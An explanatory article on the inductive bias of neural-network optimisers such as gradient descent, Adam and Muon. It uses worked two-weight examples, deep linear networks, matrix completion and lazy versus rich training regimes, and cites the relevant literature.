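# What small, analysable models show about the inductive bias of optimisers

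## What is an optimiser's inductive bias, and why study it in small models?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A single number, the loss, measures how far the outputs are from their targets. The gradient of the loss tells us, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The oldest optimiser, gradient descent, moves the weights a small step against the gradient. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, and Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024, process the gradient further before taking the step.

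Most modern networks have more weights than their training examples can determine, so many different weight settings bring the training loss to zero. These settings give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs on other inputs. The starting point and the optimiser determine which of them training reaches. An optimiser's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. Much of the mathematical literature calls this "implicit bias", in contrast to an explicit penalty added to the loss.

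### Two weights and one equation

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to show this. It multiplies the first input by $x$ and the second by $y$, then adds the results. There is one training example, the input (2, 1) with target 5, so the model fits perfectly at every point on the line $2x + y = 5$.

With the loss $\tfrac12(2x+y-5)^2$, the gradient is $(2x+y-5)$ times (2, 1), which equals (−10, −5) at the origin. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 goes from the origin to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875). The error halves at each step, and the path runs straight to (2, 1). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves both weights by the same amount. With a step size of 1/3, it reaches (5/3, 5/3) in five steps.

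Both models now fit exactly, and the gradient is zero at both, so further training changes nothing. On the new input (0, 3), the first model outputs 3 and the second outputs 5. On (2, −3), they output 1 and −5/3, so they would assign this input to different classes if the sign of the output decided the class.

Of all the points on the line, the end point (2, 1) is nearest the origin in ordinary distance, and the end point (5/3, 5/3) has the smallest maximum coordinate. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why gradient descent reaches the nearest perfect fit in any linear model with squared loss. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that those inputs span. Only one perfect fit can be reached this way, and it is the one closest to the start. Step size and the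 random choice of examples do not affect the result, provided training converges.

### The update rules

Write $w_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. Gradient descent is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates $g_t$ from a random batch of the data. Theorists often let the steps shrink towards zero, which turns gradient descent into the differential equation $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, called gradient flow. Gradient flow discards the effects of step size and is much easier to solve.

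Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t .$$

The average smooths out noise between batches. In the two-weight problem, it changes the speed of training but leaves the end point at (2, 1), because an average of multiples of (2, 1) is also a multiple of (2, 1).

Adam keeps a second running average, this time of squared gradients, and divides by its square root, weight by weight:

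$$v_t = \beta_2\, v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

(Real implementations also correct the first few steps and add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Adam takes steps of similar size for a weight with consistently large gradients and one with consistently small gradients. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) points out that turning off both averages leaves $g_t/\sqrt{g_t^2}$, the sign of the gradient. Theorists therefore use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. In the two-weight problem, the stand-in is accurate even with the averages on, because the first gradient entry is always twice the second. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ cancels that factor of two, so Adam also travels along the diagonal to (5/3, 5/3).

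Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, $w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$. When the decay is a penalty in the loss, Adam rescales its gradient along with the rest. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately, which is why its weight decay is called "decoupled".

Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, and describing its step requires the singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes any matrix $G$ as a sum of pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and writes the result along one direction in the output. In symbols, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1,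 −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

Muon averages gradients with momentum and then replaces the resulting matrix with one that has the same directions but strengths (singular values) all close to one. Ideally the replacement would be $UV^\top$, which Bernstein and Newhouse describe as the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix to $G$. Computing the singular value decomposition exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *Muon*, the default is five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, with momentum 0.95 and decoupled weight decay. The procedure first scales the matrix down, and each round then applies the polynomial $3.4445s - 4.775s^3 + 2.0315s^5$ to every singular value $s$. The final values are only roughly one. For example, a scaled singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. PyTorch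 restricts Muon to the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends AdamW or another standard method for the other parameters, so a "Muon run" normally uses two optimisers.

Spectral descent is Muon with no momentum and with the exact $UV^\top$. Most of the theory concerns this version.

### Three norms, three steepest steps

In their simplified forms, these rules all choose the step that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient alone does not determine that step, because a longer step in the same direction always gives a larger predicted drop. One therefore has to limit the size of the step, and there are several reasonable measures of a matrix's size, called norms.

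Let $G$ be the gradient and $D$ the step subtracted from the weights. To first order, the loss drops by $\langle G, D\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries of $G$ and $D$. We choose $D$ to make this drop as large as possible while keeping the norm of $D$ at or below one.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, the ordinary length of a matrix treated as a vector. Under this limit, the best $D$ is the gradient divided by its length. The max norm is the largest absolute entry. It limits each entry separately, so the best $D$ has entries of +1 or −1 that match the signs of the gradient, which gives sign descent. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The singular value decomposition of $G$ gives $\langle G, D\rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i^\top D v_i$. No factor $u_i^\top D v_i$ can exceed one when the singular values of $D$ are at most one,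 and $D = UV^\top$ makes every factor equal to one, so it is the best choice.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) presents the three alongside their momentum versions. The table adds a worked example. The model has a two-by-two weight matrix $W$, which starts at zero. The training input $A$ is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the target for $\langle A, W\rangle$ is 12.

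| Norm that limits the step | Steepest step | With momentum | Exact fit reached (rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | gradient divided by its length | normalised momentum descent | (2.4, 1.2), (1.2, 2.4) |
| Max | sign of each entry | Signum, a relative of Adam | (2, 2), (2, 2) |
| Spectral | $UV^\top$ | Muon, with exact arithmetic | (3, 0), (0, 3) |

All three matrices fit the training example. On an input that contains only a 1 in the top right corner they output 1.2, 2 and 0. The singular values show where the difference comes from. The gradient has two components in the ratio 3 to 1, and gradient descent keeps that ratio. Spectral descent makes the two equal. Sign descent happens to remove the weaker one altogether, since a matrix of identical entries has only one nonzero singular value. (Nothing forces sign descent to do this in general. It depends on how the pattern of signs lines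 up with the singular directions.)

Beyond simple regression problems, an optimiser does not always find the solution that is smallest in its own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give a problem with three weights and two examples in which steepest descent under a different norm ends at a point that depends on the step size. Even with infinitesimal steps, it does not reach the smallest solution in that norm. The problems above avoid this because they have a single training example, which keeps the gradient on one line throughout.

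In classification with the exponential or logistic loss, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the relevant outcome is the direction in which they grow. Gunasekar and colleagues proved for the exponential loss that steepest descent under any norm, with small enough steps, approaches the largest margin measured in that norm. The margin is the smallest score by which the model gets any training example right, for weights of a fixed size.

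Such results for spectral descent do not all carry over to Muon as people run it. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that when practical Muon trains a linear classifier, it ends at the Frobenius solution, the one gradient descent finds, rather than the spectral one. Practical Muon divides the gradient matrix by its length plus a constant of $10^{-7}$, which prevents division by zero. As the classifier fits its data, the gradient shrinks until the constant dominates the denominator. From then on the update is the gradient times a fixed number, as in gradient descent.

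The proof requires a very small step size, though. With logistic loss, training examples of unit length, and Muon's default settings except for momentum, which is turned off, the learning rate can be at most about $8 \times 10^{-10}$, roughly a millionth of PyTorch's default. With the default momentum, a separate, stricter condition limits it to about $3 \times 10^{-21}$. These conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary, but the proofs describe what happens very late in a very slow run. The result is better evidence that a forgotten constant can change the answer than that Muon has the same bias as gradient descent in ordinary training.

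### When the end point matters

A difference in weights matters in practice only if it affects how the model performs on new data. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a classification problem on which gradient descent makes no test errors, while Adam and related methods misclassify nearly half of the test examples.

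The mechanism is the same as in the two-weight problem. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) works through a version in which the first feature of each input equals its label, +1 or −1, the next two are always 1, and the others belong to individual examples. An adaptive method gives the first three features equal weight. An unseen example's score is then proportional to its label plus two, which is always positive, so the model classifies every unseen example as positive. The two constant features carry no information about the label. They get weight because a surplus of positive examples in the training data gives their gradients the right sign, and a method that ignores gradient magnitudes treats a slight surplus like a perfect correlation. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) extended the result to plain sign descent, so taking the sign is enough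 to cause the failure.

*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which gradient descent assigns every unseen example to the positive class, while an adaptive method, including Adam in most instances, identifies the correct class. These constructions show that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a model generalises, and that the better choice depends on the task.

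### What small models offer

A hand-built linear problem is one kind of toy model, which is a network and task simplified until researchers can solve the training mathematically or interpret all the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly and then use to build intuition about messier systems. The paper also notes that researchers can record every weight and gradient of any network. In a large network, however, there are too many of them, interacting in too complicated a way, for the record to explain much.

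A toy model can be simple enough to solve exactly. We can then work out what the optimiser will do at every moment, and for which starting points, whereas an experiment samples only a few. We can also know the correct answers. If the task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 possible questions, and we can check a trained network on all of them to see whether it has learned addition or a partial substitute. For a corpus of web text, nobody can write down the correct function to compare against. Small models also make it practical to repeat experiments. Two networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, may turn out differently, so comparing two optimisers takes many seeds for each. Those runs take minutes each for a small network but are very expensive for a large language model.

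Most of the work uses three testbeds. One is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity between them. It can only compute linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the weights multiply one another. Under suitable conditions, the equations describing its training still have exact solutions, in which the network learns the strongest components of the task first.

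Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. Small networks learn it well enough that researchers can work out the algorithm in the weights. These networks also often show grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect.

The third testbed is the transformer, the architecture of language models, cut down to one or two layers. Its attention layers determine which earlier parts of a text the model uses, and some theorists simplify them further into linear attention to keep the mathematics tractable.

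Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each current nonlinear toy model captures only part of the training dynamics and that no common framework unifies these models.

### Speed and solution

Researchers mostly compare optimisers by speed. For instance, PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page lists, among Muon's results, a 1.35-fold improvement in the record time for training a network to the performance of GPT-2 (small), an early language model. Such records measure the time taken to reach a fixed level of performance. Two models that reach the target in the same time could still differ in any respect the target does not measure.

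Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the field should judge optimisers by the solutions they produce as well as by their speed. They think the habit of looking only at speed comes from convex optimisation, the study of bowl-shaped losses, where every good method ends at the bottom. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can end in different ones. They add that the architecture fixes which functions a network could represent, but training can reach only some of them, and the optimiser helps determine which. They therefore propose designing optimisers to favour properties such as sparsity or resistance to forgetting, even if this makes them somewhat slower.

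An optimiser can have an inductive bias whenever a problem has more than one solution, even if the problem is convex. The two-weight loss is convex, but gradient descent and sign descent reach different solutions because its minima form a line rather than a single point.

The paper's evidence is modest, and the authors call their examples "more akin to thought experiments". In one example, a network with a single hidden layer learns three tasks in turn, each using MNIST handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. The experiment compares SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an older optimiser that reduces to spectral descent when its averaging is off. Over ten seeds, with the same starting weights for all three optimisers, Shampoo kept the best average accuracy across the tasks, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions. The authors tuned each optimiser separately and stopped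 each task by test error, so a difference in speed alone is a less likely explanation.

In a second test, a network trained on one pair of digits at a time, with one pass over the data for each pair. Adam retained high accuracy only on the last pair, while Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier ones. Fixing training at a single pass makes it more likely that the optimisers' speed affected the result, although lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the gap.

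The remaining example from Pascanu and colleagues builds on Power-propagation, an existing method that replaces each weight $\theta$ with a power of another variable, $\phi^\alpha$, so that weights near zero hardly move and the trained network comes out sparse. They observe that one can instead leave the network unchanged and multiply each gradient by a power of $|\theta|$. This supports their claim that an optimiser can carry a bias. They also raise the objection that there is no need to put the bias in the optimiser if a change to the model does the same job. They reply that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture but can change how it trains.

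Optimisers may differ in how quickly they reach a given training loss, and in what the network has learned once it gets there. An experiment can show one difference without showing the other. Testing for the second requires comparing the networks' weights or their behaviour on new inputs, either at equal training loss or after each has finished training. A comparison after an equal number of steps mixes differences in speed with differences in what the networks have learned.

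Even a clean comparison of final solutions can miss differences that arise during training. In a linear model that Vasudeva and colleagues solve exactly, gradient descent and spectral descent converge to the same solution because the data allow only one. But gradient descent learns the strongest component fastest, while spectral descent raises all components at the same rate until each reaches its final value. Halfway through training, the model trained by spectral descent does better on the rarest class. Engineers often stop training before convergence, so differences in how fast the components are learned affect the finished model.

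## What does gradient descent prefer in a deep linear network?

With two weight matrices, a deep linear network computes

$$f(x) = W_2 W_1 x .$$

A two-layer linear network computes $W_2W_1x$, which is linear in the input $x$ but not in the weights, since doubling both matrices multiplies the output by four. A single matrix $W = W_2W_1$ could compute the same function, but the second layer changes the training because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current value of the other.

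### How fast each mode grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of this network with squared error and gradient flow. Let $\Sigma_{xx}$ be the correlation matrix of the inputs and $\Sigma_{yx}$ the correlation matrix between target outputs and inputs. The weights then obey

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx})\,W_1^\top .$$

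These equations are hard to solve in general, so Saxe and colleagues made two assumptions. The first was that the inputs are whitened, meaning their features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the identity matrix. All the information about the task is then in $\Sigma_{yx}$. Its singular value decomposition splits the task into modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength $s$.

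They also assumed that the starting weights are aligned with these modes. Each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer, and no mode interferes with another. A mode then has just two numbers to learn, its weight $a$ in the first layer and its weight $b$ in the second:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

The network's strength for the mode is the product $u = ab$. By the product rule, $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. The equations also keep $a^2 - b^2$ constant throughout training, so if the two weights start equal they stay equal, and $a^2 + b^2 = 2u$. This gives

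$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error, and it shrinks as the mode is learned. The factor $u$ makes growth slow at first, since each layer can only learn through the other and both start small. The result is an S-shaped curve. Integrating the equation gives the time to get from $u_0$ to $u_f$:

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u_f\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u_f)} .$$

(One unit of time is the reciprocal of the learning rate, measured in passes over the data.)

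Take a task with two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, both starting at $u = 0.001$. The strong mode reaches half its final strength at $t = \tfrac16\ln 2999 \approx 1.33$, and the weak mode at $t = \tfrac12 \ln 999 \approx 3.45$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 0.014.

This ordering comes from the second layer. In a network with a single weight matrix and whitened inputs, each mode follows $s(1-e^{-t})$ when it starts from zero, so every mode is half learned at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever its strength. (The single-layer model of Vasudeva and colleagues does learn strong components first, but only because its inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Whitening removes that difference.)

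*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses this contrast to model how children acquire concepts. The network receives an item, such as a canary or an oak, and predicts its properties. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the modes that separate birds from fish or flowers from trees, because it accounts for more of the data. A two-layer network therefore learns the broad distinction first, in a fairly sudden transition, and the finer ones later.

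### Plateaus and saddle points

In the two-mode example, the loss $\tfrac12\sum(s-u)^2$ starts at about 5. It falls to 0.5 when the network learns the strong mode, then to zero when it learns the weak mode. If the weights start small enough, the loss stays nearly flat before each drop.

These plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. At $a = b = 0$ neither weight can move, because each one's gradient is proportional to the other. The loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. At another saddle, the network has learned the strong mode perfectly and none of the weak one. At a third, it has learned only the weak mode, but training from small equal weights does not go near this saddle.

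Reducing the starting weights lengthens the plateaus without slowing the transitions. When $u_0$ is one millionth, the half-way times become 2.49 for the strong mode and 6.91 for the weak one. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of a mode's strength still takes 0.73 time units for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. Theorists call this pattern of plateaus and transitions saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe the time to escape each saddle as proportional to $1/s$, and contrast this with spectral descent, which learns all modes at the same speed.

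At each plateau the network computes a simplified version of the task. After learning the first $k$ modes, it has the best approximation of rank $k$, where the rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. This is why people say gradient descent on these networks has a simplicity bias. A narrow hidden layer can stop the process partway. Saxe and colleagues point out that if the layer has room for only $N$ modes, the only stable end point is the one with the $N$ strongest, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

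### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

Real inputs are rarely white, but the solution still holds if the input correlations have the same principal directions as the modes of the task. Each mode then follows $du/dt = 2u(s - \lambda u)$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the inputs along that direction. The final value changes to $s/\lambda$, but the early growth rate is still $2s$, so a mode with a large $s$ is learned first even if its final weight is small.

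Saxe and colleagues found that MNIST approximately meets this condition. According to Vasudeva and colleagues, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested a weaker version on several standard datasets, including MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR. The correction to the input correlations needed for an exact match was small relative to the correlations themselves. These results suggest that the input statistics of image data roughly fit the condition, but they do not show that a nonlinear network trained on those images follows the equations.

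Aligned starting weights are also artificial, since choosing them requires knowing the answer. With random weights, the modes overlap in the hidden directions they use, and the equations gain terms that push the modes apart. Saxe and colleagues simulated this case with small random starting weights, on a task with 32 orthogonal inputs and 1,000 output features, arranged in a hierarchy. The simulated curves stayed close to the formula, with some delay.

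They also trained a tanh network on the same task and got similar curves, though they warn that the agreement probably depends on the problem. Some agreement is expected early on, because tanh is almost a straight line when the weights are small, so the network is nearly linear. As the weights grow, this stops being true, and the solution may not stay accurate.

The derivation also leaves out weight decay and the noise from random batches. Simon and colleagues cite work showing that each strengthens the tendency to learn a few components first. Gradient flow also ignores finite step sizes.

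### When many matrices fit the data

So far, only one matrix has fit the data best. A single-layer network trained on the same whitened inputs would end at the same matrix, so the second layer has affected only the path to it. To find out whether the second layer also affects the end point, we need a task where many matrices fit the data perfectly.

The usual test problem is matrix completion, where some entries of an unknown matrix are given and the task is to fill in the rest. The known entries are the training examples, and the missing ones are the test examples. In a film recommendation system, for example, the rows are users, the columns are films and the entries are ratings. If the true matrix has low rank, a method biased towards low-rank solutions can recover it from relatively few entries. More generally, each training example can give a weighted sum of entries, $\langle A_i, W\rangle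 = y_i$, instead of a single entry.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries in general. They wrote the matrix as $X = UU^\top$, which behaves like a two-layer linear network, and ran gradient descent on $U$. With small starting weights and small steps, gradient descent recovered the matrix well, even though nothing limited the rank of the solution.

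They noticed that the solutions had a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They conjectured that as the starting weights and the step size shrink towards zero, gradient descent converges to the solution that fits the data perfectly and has the smallest nuclear norm.

The 2-by-2 problem from the previous section shows why this is plausible. Its one training example was the matrix $A$ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and a target of 12, and gradient descent on a single matrix $W$ ended at a fit with singular values 3.6 and 1.2. If we replace $W$ by $W_2W_1$ and start both factors at $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times the identity, the product under gradient flow is $\alpha\,e^{2cA}$, where $c$ grows until the example fits. Since $A$ has singular values 3 and 1, the product has singular values $\alpha e^{6c}$ and $\alpha e^{2c}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, these end at about 3.995 and 0.016.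 As $\alpha$ shrinks, the solution approaches the matrix whose entries are all 2, which has rank one. Its nuclear norm is 4, the lowest of any perfect fit, compared with 4.8 for the single-layer solution.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that $A_iA_j = A_jA_i$ for every pair. In that case the same exponential formula works for any number of examples. When the matrices do not commute, as in most matrix completion problems, the order of the updates matters and the proof no longer applies.

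### Is it a norm, or is it rank?

Arora, Hu and colleagues tested the conjecture by adding layers (*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, 2019). They showed that the proof for commuting measurements works at any depth and gives the same nuclear-norm solution. One might therefore expect depth to make no difference if the conjecture held in general.

The experiments used linear networks to complete random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. Every hidden layer had 100 units, so the architecture did not restrict the rank. With many known entries, networks of all depths recovered the matrix, as did minimising the nuclear norm directly. With few known entries, three- and four-layer networks did clearly better than two-layer ones. The networks' solutions also had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum, but a lower effective rank, a smooth version of rank that gives little weight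 to small singular values. Gradient descent therefore appeared to favour low rank over low nuclear norm. The experiments with few entries are better evidence for this because, with many entries, minimising rank and minimising nuclear norm give the same matrix.

Their analysis explains the effect of depth. In a network of $N$ layers, each singular value $\sigma$ of the product matrix changes at the rate

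$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = N\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N} \times (\text{pull of the gradient along that direction}).$$

With one layer, the power of $\sigma$ is zero, so the size of a singular value has no effect on its speed. Under an equal pull, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times faster than one of 0.01 with two layers, and about 460 times faster with three. In the 2-by-2 problem, adding a third layer reduces the unwanted second strength from 0.016 to 0.003 for the same starting product.

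Under the formula, the order of learning is also more pronounced with three layers than with two. In the two-mode example, the half-way times are about 3.1 and 9.1 with three layers, compared with 1.33 and 3.45 with two.

The analysis assumes that the layers start balanced, which is the matrix version of starting with $a = b$. This holds exactly if every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity, and approximately if all weights start near zero. In the experiments, smaller starting weights pushed the two-layer networks towards lower rank but had no visible effect on the deeper ones. Arora and colleagues say a two-layer network might match a deeper one, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

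Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found a problem in which low rank and small norm are in direct conflict. It is a 2-by-2 matrix with one missing entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $w = 0$ both singular values are 1, and the nuclear norm is at its minimum. At $w = 10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much larger and much closer to rank one. No value of $w$ gives exactly rank one, but the matrix gets closer to it as $w$ grows.

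Gradient flow from balanced weights never changes the sign of the product matrix's determinant, which is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Every perfect fit has determinant −1. If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive as the two off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0, so the top left entry, $w$, must grow. When the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01, $w$ must be about 100 or more. As the loss goes to zero, $w$ goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

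With the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time, however small the weights are. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two layers that start from a multiple of the identity, and they relied on experiments for other cases. The problem persists if the known zero is replaced by a small number $\epsilon$. The norms then stay finite, but they can still be far above the minimum, and the excess grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

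This did not strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, which applies only when training converges to a finite matrix. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the limit is finite. Gradient flow from tiny weights approaches a perfect fit with nuclear norm 20,002, although another perfect fit has nuclear norm 400.

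They also proposed greedy low-rank learning as a replacement for the conjecture. The procedure starts from the zero matrix and finds the single direction in which the loss falls fastest. It adds a tiny component along that direction, then trains with the rank limited to one until the gradient vanishes. If the result is the best possible fit, it stops. Otherwise it adds the direction that now lowers the loss fastest, allows rank two, and trains again.

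This is saddle-to-saddle dynamics for problems with missing data. Near zero, the weights grow exponentially along every direction in which the loss falls, and growth along the steepest direction soon dominates. Li and colleagues argue that in two-layer networks, gradient flow from vanishingly small weights follows the greedy procedure, provided one direction is always strictly steepest and some further technical conditions hold. For deeper networks, they proved that gradient flow matches the procedure only in the early part of training, but the starting weights don't need to be nearly as small. This fits with Arora and colleagues having to shrink the weights only for two-layer networks.

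The greedy account also explains why the missing entry in Razin and Cohen's matrix keeps growing. A rank-one matrix can fit the three known entries as closely as we like but never exactly, so the rank-one stage never ends.

The preference for low rank is better supported than any preference for a small norm. Minimising the nuclear norm is still the right description when the measurements commute, and a good one when there is enough data that the lowest-rank and smallest-norm solutions are the same matrix. Even "low rank" is slightly too strong, because a greedy procedure does not always find the solution of lowest rank. Some evidence suggests that the tendency extends beyond linear networks. Razin and Cohen replaced the matrix with a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions, which corresponds to a certain nonlinear network. Gradient descent again tended towards low rank, here meaning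 tensor rank.

### Lazy and rich training

All of these results need small starting weights. To see what large ones do, return to a single mode with weights $a$ and $b$, and let them start unequal. Write $c$ for the constant $a^2 - b^2$. Then $a^2 + b^2 = \sqrt{c^2+4u^2}$, and the strength of the mode obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{c^2 + 4u^2}\,(s-u).$$

When $c = 0$, this is the earlier equation. If $c$ is much larger than $s$, the square root hardly changes during training, and the error in every mode shrinks at the same rate, as in a single-layer network.

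If each mode in the two-mode example instead starts at $a = 10$ and $b = 0.0001$, the product is still 0.001, so the network initially computes the same function as before. Both modes now reach half strength at about 0.007 time units, so the network no longer learns the strong one first. To fit the strong mode, $b$ grows to 0.3 while $a$ changes by less than 0.05%.

This is lazy training, in which the network fits the data while its internal features barely change; in rich training they change substantially. The one-mode formula still requires weights aligned with the modes, but *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), by Dominé and colleagues, extends exact solutions to a wider class of starting weights.

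Lazy and rich training can also end at different solutions. The simplest model that shows this is a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature passes through its own chain of weights. Simon and colleagues cite Woodworth and colleagues (2020) for the finding that the inductive bias of such networks depends strongly on the starting weights.

The two-weight problem from the previous section is enough to show it. The model has to satisfy $2x + y = 5$, and gradient descent from the origin ended at (2, 1). Now make each weight a product, $x = a_1b_1$ and $y = a_2b_2$. Start both first-layer weights at $\kappa$ and both second-layer weights at zero, so that the model always starts at the origin. Gradient flow then gives

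$$x = \tfrac{\kappa^2}{2}\sinh(2r), \qquad y = \tfrac{\kappa^2}{2}\sinh(r),$$

where $r$ grows until the equation holds.

| Starting scale $\kappa$ | End point $(x, y)$ | Growth of $a_1$ during training | Output on the new input (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | 1.0002-fold | 3.00 |
| 1 | (2.17, 0.66) | 1.7-fold | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | (2.46, 0.08) | 16-fold | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | (2.50, 0.01) | 158-fold | 0.02 |

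At large scales, $r$ stays small, so $\sinh$ is nearly linear and the solution is the one closest to the origin in Euclidean distance. At small scales, $\sinh$ acts like an exponential, so the weight with the larger gradient outgrows the other. The solution approaches (2.5, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and ignores the second input. Gunasekar and colleagues proved a general version of the small-scale result for models in which each weight is the square of a parameter. If the solution converges to a perfect fit as the starting weights shrink to zero, that fit has the smallest possible sum of absolute values.

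Every row of the table uses the same optimiser, so what gradient descent prefers depends on how the model is parameterised and where it starts, as well as on the update rule. This matters when comparing optimisers, because a difference between gradient descent and Adam at one starting scale may shrink or reverse at another.

According to the literature reviewed in *Adaptive and Implicit Regularization for Matrix Completion* (2022), networks that start in the lazy regime show no bias towards low-rank matrices.

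Nonlinear networks can also be lazy or rich, and multiplying the output by a constant is enough to switch them from one regime to the other. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the hidden weights hardly moved, though the loss also fell. A network can also change regime during training, and one explanation of grokking is based on this change.

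Very wide networks become lazy under the standard scaling of their starting weights, unless one also scales down the output layer. Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, but Simon and colleagues note that they cannot adapt their features to the task, so theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs. They also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy. If so, the results on saddles and low rank may describe training from scratch better than fine-tuning.

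## How does the answer change when the optimiser changes?

Under gradient descent, a two-layer linear network learns strong modes before weak ones, and its loss plateaus before it learns each one. Both effects depend on the size of the gradient along each mode. Spectral descent keeps the gradient's directions but discards those sizes, so both effects disappear.

### One rate for every mode

Return to the network with white inputs and starting weights aligned with the modes. A mode of strength $s$ has weight $a$ in the first layer and $b$ in the second, and gradient flow increases $a$ at the rate $b(s-ab)$. The first layer's gradient matrix contains one such rate for each mode. Since every mode has its own input direction and its own hidden direction, these rates are the singular values of the matrix. Spectral descent replaces each nonzero singular value with one, and does the same in the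 second layer. With very small steps, this gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 1 \qquad \text{until } ab = s .$$

From a start near zero, $a = b = t$, so the strength of the mode is $t^2$. When the strength reaches $s$, the gradient along the mode vanishes and growth stops. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that each mode follows $u(t) = \min(t^2, s)$, for any number of modes. A mode therefore takes $\sqrt{s}$ units of time to learn, and weaker modes finish first.

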